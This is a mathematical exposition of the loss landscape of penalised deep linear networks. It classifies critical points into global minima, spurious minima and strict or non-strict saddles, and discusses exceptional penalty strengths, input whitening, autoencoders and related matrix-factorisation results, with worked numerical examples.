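A smaller example shows how unequal penalties can create spurious minima. Take Y = diag(1, 0.95) and one hidden unit. Let the penalty strengths be 0.01 and 1 for the two incoming weights, and 1 and 0.01 for the two outgoing weights. Fitting the singular value 1 gives a loss of 1.09, and fitting 0.95 gives a loss of 1.18. Either solution uses one weakly penalized weight and one strongly penalized weight, and the penalty is 0.2 per unit of their product. If the hidden unit turns halfway between the two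 directions, both layers use a strongly penalized weight, and the penalty rises to 1.01 per unit of product. The solution with loss 1.18 is therefore a local minimum. If every weight had a penalty strength of 0.1, it would be a strict saddle.

Ziyin and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that a penalty can cause spurious minima, but note that neither contains a general proof. They prove it for layered networks by identifying the same local minimum in every deep network, whatever the data. Earlier proofs of bad minima in nonlinear networks without a penalty depended strongly on the data, and some used data constructed for the purpose.

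### Why the theorems for unpenalised networks still hold

Kawaguchi's theorem and its successors rule out spurious minima at every depth, but only for the loss without a penalty. With a penalty, the origin is a local minimum for every positive λ. For three scalar weights, the barrier around it is at w ≈ λ/y and has a height of about λ³/y². With y = 1 and λ = 0.001, it is at w ≈ 0.001 and about 10⁻⁹ high. As λ goes to zero, the barrier moves toward the origin, and at λ = 0 the local minimum becomes the non-strict saddle of the unpenalised loss.

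The proofs for the unpenalised loss fail when a penalty is added because they rely on moving the weights without changing the loss. Lu and Kawaguchi move the weights of a local minimum in this way until the weight matrices have enough rank, and then show that the minimum is global. For (abc − 1)², such a move takes the weights from the origin to (1, 1, 0). The product stays at zero, so the loss stays at 1, and increasing c then lowers the loss to zero. With a penalty of strength 0.1, the same move raises the loss from 1 to 1.2. Increasing c from there still lowers the loss, but this no longer rules out a local minimum at the origin, because the loss rises along the path from the origin to (1, 1, 0).

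The difference also appears in the problem for a single product m. With three or more layers, the function (m − y)² + Lλ|m|^(2/L) has a local minimum at m = 0 because the penalty has infinite slope there. This function depends only on m, not on the individual layer weights, so the minimum comes from the effect of the layer penalties on small products rather than from factorising M.

According to Ziyin and colleagues, Kawaguchi had attributed bad minima to nonlinear activation functions, and Laurent and von Brecht had attributed them to losses without a well-defined slope. A penalised deep linear network has neither feature, since its activations are linear and its loss is a polynomial in the weights. It still has a spurious minimum whenever the penalty is positive and the target is strong enough to be worth fitting.

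## Which critical points of a deeper penalised network are strict saddles?

With three or more layers, a critical point of F is a strict saddle if a hidden unit is on the barrier between shrinking to zero and growing to its full size, or if the network fits a weak singular value of Y and leaves out a stronger one. Every other critical point is a local minimum, except at finitely many penalty strengths. Chen and colleagues prove this for every target matrix and every choice of layer widths, starting from a formula for all the critical points.

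### The weights at a critical point

Because the layers are balanced at a critical point, rotating the hidden layers turns the network into separate chains without changing the loss or the type of the point. A chain passes through one unit in each hidden layer. Its incoming weights are wv for a unit vector v, its outgoing weights are wu for a unit vector u, and every connection in between has weight w. The chain contributes w^L·uvᵀ to M.

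For a chain with w > 0, the gradient equation of the last layer becomes

w^(L−1)(Y − M)v = λwu.

Since Mv = w^L·u, it follows that Yv = (w^L + λ/w^(L−2))u, and the first layer's equation gives the matching result for Yᵀ. The vectors u and v are therefore singular vectors of Y. If y is their singular value, then

w^L + λ/w^(L−2) = y.

Multiplying by w^(L−1) gives a polynomial equation that also has the root w = 0, for a singular value that no chain fits:

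w^(2L−1) − yw^(L−1) + λw = 0.

With two layers, the equation for a chain is w² + λ = y, which has at most one positive solution. With three or more, the term λ/w^(L−2) grows without limit as w approaches zero. The left-hand side of the equation for a chain then falls from infinity to a lowest value y* at some weight w*, and rises again. The lowest point is at

w* = ((L − 2)λ/L)^(1/(2L−2)), with y* = w*^L·(2L − 2)/(L − 2).

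If y is below y*, the only root is zero. If y is above y*, there are also two positive roots, a small one below w* and a large one above it. If y equals y*, the two positive roots merge into a double root at w*. For three layers and λ = 0.1, w* is about 0.427 and y* is about 0.312. A singular value of 1 has the small root 0.100 and the large root 0.964. These are the barrier and the global minimum of the scalar example with the same penalty.

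A critical point therefore amounts to choosing zero, the small root or the large root for each singular value of Y, with no more nonzero choices than the narrowest layer has units. If Y has ten distinct singular values above y* and every hidden layer has at least ten units, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 types of critical point. Each type is a family of weights, because orthogonal matrices can rotate every hidden layer.

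Repeated singular values only add rotations among their own singular vectors. Many earlier analyses assumed distinct singular values, but Chen and colleagues point out that a matrix of labels for K classes typically has K equal singular values.

### The classification

A critical point *skips* a singular value of Y if it leaves that value at zero while fitting a smaller one. For three or more layers, the classification is:

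- If any chain has the small root, or the point skips a singular value, it is a strict saddle.
- If every chain has the large root and the point skips nothing, it is a local minimum.
- If at least one chain has the double root, no chain has the small root and the point skips nothing, it is a non-strict saddle.

There are no local maxima, because F is strictly convex in each layer when the others stay fixed.

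For each singular value that the layer widths allow the network to fit, a global minimum uses either zero or the large root, whichever gives the lower loss. Any other local minimum is spurious.

Each local minimum fits the r largest singular values for some r, so there is one type for each possible rank r. With ten distinct singular values above y* and wide hidden layers, r can be anything from 0 to 10, which gives 11 types of local minimum. The other 59,038 types of critical point are strict saddles.

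### Resizing a chain at the small root

The first descent direction changes every weight in one chain by the same amount. If all the weights in the chain equal w, its part of the loss is (w^L − y)² + Lλw², and the slope of this function is

2Lw^(L−1)·(w^L + λ/w^(L−2) − y).

The bracket is positive below the small root, negative between the roots and positive above the large root. The loss along this line therefore has a local maximum at the small root, and either shrinking or growing a chain there lowers the loss.

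The curvature per unit of distance in the weights is

2Lw^(2L−2) − 2(L − 2)λ,

which is an eigenvalue of the Hessian. It is negative exactly when w is below w*, so every small root gives a strict saddle and no large root has this flaw. Kamber and Parhi's formula for the curvature of the scalar loss at a global minimum is the same expression, evaluated at the large root.

The downward curvature along this line is at most 2(L − 2)λ, which is 0.0004 for four layers and λ = 0.0001. Such a saddle is strict but almost flat in the direction of escape.

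### Turning a chain towards a stronger direction

The second descent direction applies when the point skips a singular value. Suppose that a chain with weight w fits yᵢ, and that no chain fits the larger value yⱼ. Add tvⱼ to the chain's incoming weights and tuⱼ to its outgoing weights, and leave the middle layers alone. Three things change:

- The two off-diagonal entries of M that link the directions i and j become tw^(L−1), which adds 2w^(2L−2)t² to the error.
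- The chain starts to fit yⱼ with strength w^(L−2)t², which changes the error by −2yⱼw^(L−2)t² + w^(2L−4)t⁴.
- The new weights add 2λt² to the penalty.

The chain's own equation says that w^(2L−2) + λ = yᵢw^(L−2), so the total simplifies to

2w^(L−2)(yᵢ − yⱼ)t² + w^(2L−4)t⁴.

The second derivative at t = 0 is 4w^(L−2)(yᵢ − yⱼ), which is negative because yⱼ is larger than yᵢ. The move covers a distance of √2·t, so the curvature per unit of distance is half of this. For two layers, it is −2(yⱼ − yᵢ), the same as for turning a hidden unit. In a deeper network, the factor w^(L−2) makes the curvature weaker for chains with small weights. Along this line, the loss falls by exactly (yⱼ − yᵢ)² before rising.

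Rotating the incoming and outgoing weights by 90 degrees lowers the loss by 2w^L(yⱼ − yᵢ). The middle layers can stay fixed because they carry the chain's signal whichever direction it comes from.

If yᵢ and yⱼ are equal, the turn leaves the loss unchanged. For example, when Y = diag(1, 1) and a network fits only one of the two directions, the direction it leaves out is no stronger than the one it fits, and the network is at a local minimum if it uses the large root.

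### Why the remaining points are minima

Neither move lowers the loss at a point where every chain has the large root and nothing stronger is missing. To show that no other move does either, Chen and colleagues use a lower bound on F that depends only on the singular values of M. Let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be these singular values. By Mirsky's inequality, the error is at least the sum of (σᵢ − yᵢ)², with both lists in decreasing order, and the penalty is at least Lλ times the sum of σᵢ^(2/L). Writing wᵢ for σᵢ^(1/L), we get

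F ≥ the sum over i of (wᵢ^L − yᵢ)² + Lλwᵢ².

At a critical point that skips nothing, F equals this sum. If all its chains have the large root, every wᵢ is at a local minimum of its own term, because the large root is a local minimum and, when L ≥ 3, so is zero. A small change to the layers changes the singular values of M only slightly, so neither the terms nor F can decrease.

The argument fails for a point that skips a singular value, because the bound pairs the largest singular value of M with the largest singular value of Y, which the point does not fit. F is higher than the bound at that point, so the bound does not rule out a decrease in F.

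*Implicit bias of SGD in L₂-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) proves a similar correspondence for networks that fill in the missing entries of a matrix. If the weights are a local minimum of their penalised loss, then M is a local minimum of the error plus Lλ Σᵢ σᵢ^(2/L), and every local minimum of that function comes from a local minimum in the weights. For a small enough penalty, all other critical points of the penalised loss have a direction of negative curvature.

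When only some entries of Y are known, the local minima of a deeper penalised network can have a higher rank than the data require, because many matrices agree with the known entries. If Y is fully known, a local minimum cannot have a higher rank than Y, since a chain can fit only a positive singular value.

### A worked example

Take three layers, Y = diag(2, 1, 0.2), λ = 0.1 and hidden layers at least three units wide. The value 0.2 is below y* ≈ 0.312, so no chain can fit it, and it adds 0.04 to the loss at every critical point. The value 2 has the roots 0, 0.050 and 1.243, and the value 1 has the roots 0, 0.100 and 0.964. Choosing one root for each value gives nine types of critical point. For each saddle, the last column of the table gives the curvature along one of the two moves.

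| Weight for y = 2 | Weight for y = 1 | Rank of M | Loss | Type | Curvature along a descent move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0400 | Spurious minimum | |
| 1.243 | 0 | 1 | 1.5098 | Spurious minimum | |
| 1.243 | 0.964 | 2 | 0.7995 | Global minimum | |
| 0 | 0.964 | 1 | 4.3296 | Strict saddle | −1.93 (turning) |
| 0.050 | 0 | 1 | 5.0403 | Strict saddle | −0.200 (resizing) |
| 0 | 0.100 | 1 | 5.0410 | Strict saddle | −0.199 (resizing) |
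| 0.050 | 0.100 | 2 | 5.0413 | Strict saddle | −0.200 (resizing) |
| 0.050 | 0.964 | 2 | 4.3299 | Strict saddle | −0.200 (resizing) |
| 1.243 | 0.100 | 2 | 1.5108 | Strict saddle | −0.199 (resizing) |

Two of the saddles connect neighbouring minima. Growing a chain for the value 2 from the origin raises the loss from 5.0400 to 5.0403 at the first saddle, then lowers it to 1.5098. Growing a second chain for the value 1 raises the loss to 1.5108 at the second saddle, then lowers it to 0.7995. These rises are very small compared with the drops that follow, but the first two minima still have a barrier on every side.

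The small roots barely change the product M. A chain with weight 0.050 contributes only 0.000125 to it, so the saddle at 5.0403 and the minimum at the origin give almost the same network output.

The point that fits 1 but not 2 is a local minimum if the weight matrices are restricted to be diagonal. The loss then splits into three separate scalar problems, one for each diagonal entry of Y. The weights for the value 1 are at a nonzero local minimum, and the weights for the other two values are at the local minimum at zero. For a network with 3 × 3 layers, the Hessian over the nine diagonal weights has eigenvalues 0.4, 0.4 and 4.98 and six copies of 0.2, which are all positive.

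The full network has 27 weights, and its Hessian has exactly one negative eigenvalue at this point, −1.93. The eigenvector involves two off-diagonal weights: one connects the first input to the second hidden unit, and the other connects the second unit of the last hidden layer to the first output. Setting both to t changes the loss to

4.330 − 1.928t² + 0.930t⁴,

which falls to 3.330 at t ≈ 1.02. Turning the chain all the way instead brings the loss down to 2.537, and growing it to its new large root reaches the spurious minimum at 1.510. The figure 2.537 is also the value of the lower bound at the original point, so the turn closes the whole gap between the loss and the bound.

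The penalty makes the appearance more misleading than in the unpenalised case that Wendin and Altafini describe, by adding positive curvature in the diagonal directions that would otherwise be flat.

With hidden layers one unit wide, five of the nine types remain, and the point that fits only the 2 is the global minimum, with a loss of 1.510. Widening the hidden layers turns this point into a spurious local minimum.

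### What happens to the old non-strict saddles

The spurious minima replace saddles of the unpenalised loss. The rank test in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* implies that a balanced critical point of the unpenalised loss is a non-strict saddle if M is the best fit among matrices of its rank and a matrix of higher rank would fit better.

A weak penalty moves each such saddle slightly and adds 2λ to the curvature in every direction. Where the surface was flat to second order, it now curves upward, and the saddle becomes a local minimum. In the example, as λ goes to zero, the rank-1 minimum approaches the balanced weights whose product is diag(2, 0, 0). The neighbouring saddle with a small root approaches the same weights, and its downward curvature shrinks to zero.

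Chen and colleagues use the roots of the polynomial to separate strict from non-strict saddles of the penalised loss. The rank test, which compares the ranks of partial products, no longer works because balance forces the layers to have equal ranks at every critical point.

### The exceptional penalty strengths

A non-strict saddle needs a chain with the double root, and therefore a singular value of Y exactly equal to y*. For three layers, this happens when

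λ₁λ₂λ₃ = 27y⁴/256

for one of the singular values y. Only the product of the strengths matters, so strengths of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 give the same classification as 0.1 for every layer. For any depth L ≥ 3, the condition is

λ₁λ₂⋯λ_L = (y/c)^(2L−2), where c = ((L−2)/L)^(L/(2L−2)) + (L/(L−2))^((L−2)/(2L−2)).

Chen and colleagues prove that every critical point is a local minimum or a strict saddle if and only if the product of the penalty strengths avoids these values. Only the largest singular values matter, up to as many as the width of the narrowest layer. A chain that fits a smaller singular value must skip one of these larger ones, so the point is a strict saddle even if the chain has the double root.

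The scalar loss (abc − 1)² + λ(a² + b² + c²) has one exceptional penalty strength, λ ≈ 0.472, at which the barrier merges with the non-zero minimum. The Hessian at the merged point has eigenvalues 1.89, 1.89 and 0. Changing all three weights by a small amount t changes the loss by about 3t³, so the loss falls when t is negative. The curvature in that direction is zero, so the merged point is a saddle but not a strict one.

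For the diagonal matrix with entries 2, 1 and 0.2, the exceptional strengths are about 0.055, 0.472 and 1.191. As λ rises past each one, a chain can fit one fewer singular value. The global minimum changes at different strengths, where zero and the large root have equal loss.

| λ | Types of critical point | Ranks of the local minima | Rank of the global minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.046 | 27 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
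| 0.046 to 0.055 | 27 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 0.055 to 0.397 | 9 | 0, 1, 2 | 2 |
| 0.397 to 0.472 | 9 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 0.472 to 1 | 3 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 1.191 | 3 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Above 1.191 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The strengths 0.046, 0.397 and 1 are those at which Kamber and Parhi find that the optimal M is not unique. In this example, all saddles are strict at these strengths.

At λ ≈ 0.472, the example has six types of critical point. The only non-strict saddle is the one that fits 2 with the large root and 1 with the double root. Its loss is about 3.264, and shrinking the weaker chain to zero lowers the loss steadily to 3.139, where the network reaches a local minimum of rank 1. The point that fits only the 1, with the double root, is a strict saddle because turning its chain towards the 2 lowers the loss at second order.

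The loss surface changes gradually near the exceptional penalty strengths. For the scalar loss at λ = 0.4724, just below the exceptional value, the saddle is strict, but its downward curvature is only about 0.03, compared with 0.2 at λ = 0.1. A theorem that only classifies saddles as strict or non-strict does not distinguish the two cases.

Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *Error Bound Analysis for the Regularized Loss of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, study networks whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the narrower of the input and the output. They prove that, near every critical point, the size of the gradient is at least proportional to the distance from the set of critical points if and only if the strengths are not exceptional.

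Near the double root of the scalar loss, the slope along the line a = b = c is about 9t² at a displacement t from the root, so halving the displacement divides the slope by four instead of two. Two-layer networks never have non-strict saddles, but they do have similar exceptions. When λ equals a singular value of Y, the loss in the corresponding direction grows only with the fourth power of the distance, and the slope with the third.

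### What plots of the surface can show

Chen and colleagues also plotted the surface around three critical points of a network with four weight matrices. The input has 10 dimensions, each of the three hidden layers has 5 units, and the output has 20 dimensions, for a total of 200 weights. They drew the ten diagonal entries of Y at random between 0 and 10, set the other entries to zero, and used a penalty strength of 0.0001 for every layer. They used their formulas to construct a global minimum with a loss of 39.47, a spurious minimum with a loss of 59.31 and a strict saddle with a loss of 289.07.

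The loss at the global minimum is high, at 39.47, because the narrow hidden layers let M keep only five of the ten singular values. The squares of the other five make up almost all of this loss, and the penalty contributes less than 0.01. The loss at the spurious minimum is 19.84 higher, so if that minimum leaves out one more singular value, the value is about 4.45.

For these settings, y* is only about 0.004, and a random Y will almost certainly have all ten singular values above it. The network then has 12,585 types of critical point, so the plots cover a tiny sample of the surface. Six of these types are local minima, with ranks from 0 to 5.

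Each plot shows the loss on a plane through the critical point, spanned by two perpendicular random directions in the space of all 200 weights. The surface looks like a bowl around both minima, while around the saddle it rises in some directions and falls in others.

The method comes from earlier work on nonlinear networks. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) explain that if a plotted slice curves downward somewhere, the full surface does too. They warn that a slice that looks convex only means that upward curvature dominates on average, since a random direction mixes all the eigenvectors of the Hessian. The full surface may still curve downward in some directions.

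Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, measured how often random two-dimensional slices do not show a saddle. One test function has a saddle with 1,000 upward and 900 downward directions, all equally curved. Only about 0.5 per cent of 10,000 random slices had a saddle shape. With equal numbers of upward and downward directions, about a quarter of the slices still had no saddle shape.

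The expected curvature of a random slice is proportional to the average eigenvalue of the Hessian. For F, this average is positive at every point, including every saddle. It equals the average of the second derivatives with respect to each weight, and the penalty alone contributes 2λ to each of these. A random slice through a saddle of F therefore curves upward on average.

At the point of the three-layer example that fits 1 but not 2, the average eigenvalue is about 0.65, and only one of the 27 eigenvalues is negative. The curvature along a random direction is negative only if the direction's component along that eigenvector is large enough to outweigh the others. The saddle that Chen and colleagues plotted did show a descent, which proves that there are lower points on that plane. Their plots extend a distance of 1 from the critical point, while the weights of a chain are at most about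 1.8, so some of the visible descent may come from higher-order terms rather than the curvature at the saddle.

The bowl-shaped plots around the two minima are weaker evidence, since plots around most saddles could look the same. The lower bound on F proves that these points are minima. Each plot shows the loss relative to its own centre, so the plots also cannot show which minimum is global.

Böttcher and Wheeler recommend slicing along the eigenvectors with the largest positive and the most negative eigenvalues instead. They tested this on a trained image classifier, ResNet-56, whose Hessian had extreme eigenvalues of 5,007.9 and −16.4. In random slices the trained network appeared to be at a minimum, but the slice along the two eigenvectors showed a saddle. Finding these eigenvectors in a network that large takes an iterative computation with the Hessian. For a penalised linear network,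 the moves that resize or turn a chain give descent directions without that computation, so a plot can include one at any strict saddle.

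## How much do the results depend on the data, the loss and the penalties?

The two-layer theorem holds for any input data and any smooth convex loss if the hidden layer is wide enough. A narrow two-layer network can have spurious minima if the inputs are not whitened. For three or more layers, the full classification of critical points requires whitened inputs, the squared loss and a positive penalty on every layer.

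### Why whitening matters more with a penalty

Let C = XXᵀ/n be the input covariance and Z = TXᵀ/n the cross-covariance between targets and inputs. If C is invertible, the substitution V = W₁C^(1/2) turns unpenalised training into factorising the matrix ZC^(−1/2), but it also changes the penalty λ‖W₁‖² to λ‖VC^(−1/2)‖². The weights in V for an input direction with variance c then have penalty strength λ/c. The theorems for the penalised loss require equal strengths within each layer, so they apply here only if every input direction has the same variance.

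Kamber and Parhi cite earlier work for the claim that training a deep linear network is equivalent to matrix factorisation whenever the input covariance has full rank. This is true without a penalty but false with one. Take two scalar weights a and b, an input with variance 4, and a cross-covariance of 1. Up to a constant, the loss is

4(ab)² − 2ab + λ(a² + b²).

The lowest Hessian eigenvalue at the origin is 2(λ − 1), so the network learns a nonzero function for every λ below 1. The supposedly equivalent factorisation has target 1/√4 = ½, which would put the threshold at λ = ½. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, for two layers and one output, the global minimum is at zero exactly when ‖Z‖² ≤ λ₁λ₂, whatever the covariance. Kamber and Parhi's theorems still hold for the factorisation problem.

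The input covariance C need not have full rank either. If the inputs never vary in some direction, first-layer weights in that direction add to the penalty without changing the error, so they are zero at every critical point. The clean factorisation needs only that all the non-zero variances are equal. Whitening the inputs before training meets this condition. Alternatively, an engineer can penalise ‖W₁C^(1/2)‖² instead of ‖W₁‖².

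### Inputs that share directions with the targets

Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, solve a case between whitened and general inputs. They assume that the input singular vectors of Z are also eigenvectors of C. Each such direction then has a variance c and a cross-covariance z, and a chain of L weights of size w that fits it contributes

cw^(2L) − 2zw^L + Lλw²

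to the loss. With two layers, the best fit has size (z − λ)/c if z is above λ and zero otherwise. With three or more layers, fitting the direction is better than ignoring it only when λ is below

z^(2−2/L)/c^(1−2/L) · (L − 2)^(1−2/L)/(L − 1)^(2−2/L).

Suppose direction A has c = 4 and z = 2, and direction B has c = 1 and z = 1.5. Without a penalty, fitting a direction reduces the error by z²/c, which is 1 for A and 2.25 for B. The table shows the penalty strength at which fitting each direction stops lowering the total loss, including the penalty.

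| Weight matrices | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.630 | 0.681 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.210 |

As the penalty grows, a two-layer network stops fitting B first, although B accounts for more of the error. Deeper networks stop fitting A first. The penalty at which a two-layer network stops fitting either one depends only on z, while in very deep networks it is nearly proportional to z²/c.

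Shared directions are a special case, because the covariances of a finite training sample almost never have them, even if the underlying distribution does. Ladewig and colleagues expect the same behaviour for general covariances because earlier numerical experiments showed it.

### Narrow two-layer networks

When a two-layer network with one hidden unit is trained on directions A and B with λ = 0.9, fitting B lowers the loss by (1.5 − 0.9)² = 0.36, and fitting A lowers it by (2 − 0.9)²/4 ≈ 0.30. With whitened inputs, the worse of two such solutions is always a strict saddle, because turning the unit towards the better direction lowers the loss.

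Here, turning does not help. Start from the solution that fits A, add p to the unit's incoming weight from direction B and add q to its outgoing weight for B. The second-order change in the loss is

1.175p² + 2q² − 3pq,

which is positive unless p and q are both zero. The solution that fits A is therefore a spurious local minimum. Both solutions are local minima for λ between 5/6 and 10/9, and the global minimum switches from B to A at λ = 1. With whitened inputs, the direction that one unit keeps at the global minimum does not depend on λ.

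The cause is the same as in the earlier two-layer example, where each weight had its own penalty. After the substitution V = W₁C^(1/2), the penalty strength is λ/4 for A's incoming weights and λ for B's.

This cannot happen when the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is narrower, because the idle-unit argument for smooth convex losses applies to the squared loss with any input covariance.

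### Linear autoencoders

A linear autoencoder is a two-layer network that learns to reproduce its own input, usually through a narrow hidden layer. Chen and colleagues credit Kunin and colleagues (2019) with a complete description of its loss surface when both layers have a squared-norm penalty.

The inputs are generally not whitened, but the targets equal the inputs, so Z = C and every direction has z = c. The two-layer formula then gives a fit of 1 − λ/c for each direction the network keeps. With λ = 0.1, the fit is 0.975 for a direction with variance 4 and 0.9 for a direction with variance 1.

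Suppose that the network keeps a direction with variance cᵢ and omits one with variance cⱼ. Applying the test from the A and B example, turning a unit towards the omitted direction fails to lower the loss at second order only if

(cᵢ − cⱼ)(cⱼ + λ) ≥ 0.

The network can therefore settle only on the directions with the largest variance, no matter how narrow the hidden layer is. This depends on the targets equaling the inputs. In the A and B example, where they differ, the same test allows a spurious minimum.

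The penalty also makes the left singular vectors of W₂ the principal directions of the data, as long as the variances along those directions are distinct, because it leaves only rotations of the hidden layer free. Without a penalty, the singular vectors can differ from the principal directions.

### Other convex losses with two layers

When the hidden layer is wide enough to represent the best M but narrower than both the input and the output, whether spurious minima can appear depends on how unevenly the loss curves. The theorem by Li and colleagues requires the ratio of largest to smallest curvature to be at most 1.5 over all M of rank at most 2r and all directions of rank at most 4r, where r is the hidden width.

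For the squared loss, the second derivative in a direction D is 2tr(DCDᵀ), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The rows of a rank-one D can be parallel to any eigenvector of C, so restricting the rank of D does not relax the condition. The theorem applies to inputs whose largest variance is at most 1.5 times their smallest.

A spurious minimum can appear when the curvature is less even. Write p and q for the diagonal entries of a 2 × 2 matrix M, and r and s for the other two, and take the loss

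2(p + q − 1)² + ½(p − q − 1)² + 4(r² + s²).

The unpenalised loss is zero at M = diag(1, 0), and its largest curvature is four times its smallest. With one hidden unit and λ = 0.1, the penalised loss has a global minimum of 0.196 at M = diag(0.96, 0) and a local minimum of 1.716 at M = diag(0, 0.56). The unit cannot move gradually from the second diagonal entry to the first without creating off-diagonal entries, which sharply increase the loss. Adding a second hidden unit turns the local minimum into a strict saddle with a curvature of −3.12.

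*Burer-Monteiro factorizability of nuclear norm regularized optimization* gives the exact limit. Let k be the smaller of the input and output dimensions, r* the rank of the optimal M, and κ the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature over all directions. There are no spurious minima or non-strict saddles if r = k, or if r is at least r* and

min(r, k − r*) > ¼(κ − 1)² · min(r*, k − r).

If neither condition holds, some quadratic loss with these values has a bad critical point. When the width equals the rank of the optimal M, the condition holds only if κ is below 3. Extra hidden units allow a larger κ. For κ = 8 and r* = 2, 25 hidden units are enough when k is at least 27.

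This limit describes the worst case, so a particular loss beyond it may still be benign. The paper constructs general quadratic losses, so its examples do not show whether unequal input variances alone can produce a bad critical point at these widths.

The 2 × 2 example is a small case of matrix sensing, in which the loss depends on M only through weighted sums of its entries. In matrix completion, each of these measurements is a single entry. According to Chen and colleagues, Ge, Jin and Zheng (2017) treated sensing, completion and a version of principal component analysis that tolerates corrupted entries within one framework. They too concluded that every critical point is a global minimum or a strict saddle.

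For matrix sensing, the usual assumption is that the measurements nearly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, which keeps the curvature ratio close to 1. Li and colleagues note that spurious minima can appear without this assumption. Matrix completion needs different assumptions because the loss has zero curvature in the direction of a rank-one matrix whose only non-zero entry is unobserved. The usual ones are that the known entries are in random positions and that the target's large entries are not concentrated in a few rows or columns. Li and colleagues say their theorem covers completion from yes-or-no observations, but their curvature condition, as written, fails whenever the loss ignores an entry.

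### Three or more layers

For deeper networks with general inputs, the strongest result is Ziyin and colleagues' formula for the global minimum, which holds for a single output and any input covariance. At this minimum, every layer after the first is a rank-one matrix whose entries all have the same absolute value, and the first layer adjusts to the data. The formula also holds for layers with bias terms if the inputs and targets have mean zero.

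Without noise in the hidden units and with equal penalties, the formula reduces to ridge regression, which is linear regression with a squared-norm penalty on the coefficients. Suppose that the layers after the first multiply their signal by g in total. The best first layer then makes the network's output coefficients equal to

M = Z(C + (λ/g²)I)⁻¹.

The layers are balanced, so they all have the same norm s, and g = s^(L−1). The only remaining unknown is s, which solves

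s^L = ‖Z(C + λs^(2−2L)I)⁻¹‖.

This equation can have more than one solution and generally cannot be solved in closed form. In a three-layer network with input variances 4 and 1, both cross-covariances 1, and λ = 0.1, the global minimum has s ≈ 0.977, which corresponds to a ridge penalty of about 0.110. The penalty shrinks the coefficient of the high-variance input from its least-squares value of 0.25 to 0.243 (2.7 per cent) and the other from 1 to 0.901 (9.9 per cent). Factorising ZC^(−1/2) instead would have shrunk both by the same proportion.

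The other critical points can change in type as well as in size. With whitened inputs and distinct singular values, a deep network has at most one type of local minimum for each rank. This does not hold for directions A and B. In a three-layer network with λ = 0.6 and at least two units in each hidden layer, fitting B alone lowers the loss by 0.213 and fitting A alone lowers it by 0.036. Both solutions are rank-one local minima, and both are spurious because fitting A and B together lowers the loss by 0.249. The solution that fits only A is a local minimum for λ between about 0.553 and 0.750 and a strict saddle at weaker penalties.

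A local minimum of rank r does not always fit the directions with the r largest cross-covariances, although Ladewig and colleagues state that it does. The solution that fits only B is a counterexample, since A has the larger cross-covariance. The rule is correct for whitened inputs, which their Hessian spectrum for three layers assumes.

A full classification for general inputs is still an open problem.

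Less is known about other losses at this depth, but the local minimum at the origin does not require the squared loss, because the degree-counting argument for it holds for any smooth function of M. The two-layer theorems cannot settle the remaining questions because they compare the network with a convex problem in M. With three or more layers that problem is no longer convex, so its critical points need not be global minima either.

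### Unequal and missing penalties

When every layer has a positive penalty, the classification depends on the strengths only through their product Λ = λ₁⋯λ_L. This follows from an identity that Chen and colleagues prove for the rescaled weights V_l = √λ_l·W_l:

Λ·F(W₁, …, W_L) = ‖V_L⋯V₁ − √Λ·Y‖² + Λ(‖V₁‖² + … + ‖V_L‖²).

The right-hand side has equal strengths, and rescaling the weights preserves the type of every critical point.

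The weights and the curvature still depend on the individual penalty strengths. For (abc − 1)² with strengths 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the global minimum has the same product (0.896) and the same loss (0.290) as when every strength is 0.1. But the weights are about 1.363, 0.964 and 0.682 instead of all being 0.964, and the Hessian eigenvalues at the origin are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 instead of all being 0.2.

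If one strength is zero, Λ is zero and the rescaling fails. Ziyin and colleagues prove that a global minimum exists when all strengths are positive, but here, as with two layers, there may be none. The three-layer loss

(abc − 1)² + λ(b² + c²)

gets arbitrarily close to zero as b and c shrink and a grows, but never reaches it.

Removing the penalty from one layer removes the global minimum but leaves spurious local minima. The only critical points of the resulting loss are the points (a, 0, 0), all with loss 1. Near each of them, the loss changes by about λ(b² + c²) − 2abc, so the point is a local minimum if |a| < λ and a strict saddle if |a| > λ.

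### Penalising imbalance instead

The imbalance term from the two-layer analyses extends to deeper networks as a multiple of ‖W_lW_lᵀ − W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1}‖² for each pair of neighbouring layers. This term can replace the weight penalty. When the hidden layers are wide enough, every matrix M is a product of balanced factors, so the term doesn't shrink the singular values of the best M.

With two layers and a general loss, the known guarantees for the imbalance penalty are weaker than those for the weight penalty. According to *Burer-Monteiro factorizability of nuclear norm regularized optimization*, earlier work on the imbalance penalty left a gap between the curvature ratios that guarantee a benign surface and those with known counterexamples. When the width equals the rank of the optimal M and both are small compared with the matrix, the guarantee covers ratios below 5/3 and the counterexamples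 start at 3.

With three scalar weights, the imbalance penalty does not create a minimum at the origin. The loss

(abc − 1)² + β((a² − b²)² + (b² − c²)²)

has no penalty along the line a = b = c, so it falls steadily from 1 at the origin to 0 at (1, 1, 1). However, the penalty has degree four and adds nothing to the Hessian at the origin, so the origin remains a non-strict saddle, as it is without any penalty.

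Cautious weight decay changes the training step instead of the loss. It shrinks a weight only when the optimiser's step also moves that weight towards zero. Ladewig and colleagues note that the critical points are those of the unpenalised loss.

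## What does gradient descent do on this surface?

From almost every starting point, gradient descent with a small enough step converges to a local minimum of F. With two layers, that minimum is global. With three or more, whether it is global depends on the starting weights, and very small starting weights all shrink to zero. Convergence can be slow, because gradient descent may stay near a saddle for a long time and a weak penalty changes the weights slowly.

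### The penalty keeps the weights bounded

Gradient descent replaces the weights W by W − η∇F(W), where η is the learning rate. Convergence proofs usually assume that the Hessian's eigenvalues never exceed some number K in absolute value, and that η is below 1/K. F has no such K over the whole space of weights, because it is a polynomial of degree 2L whose curvature grows without limit.

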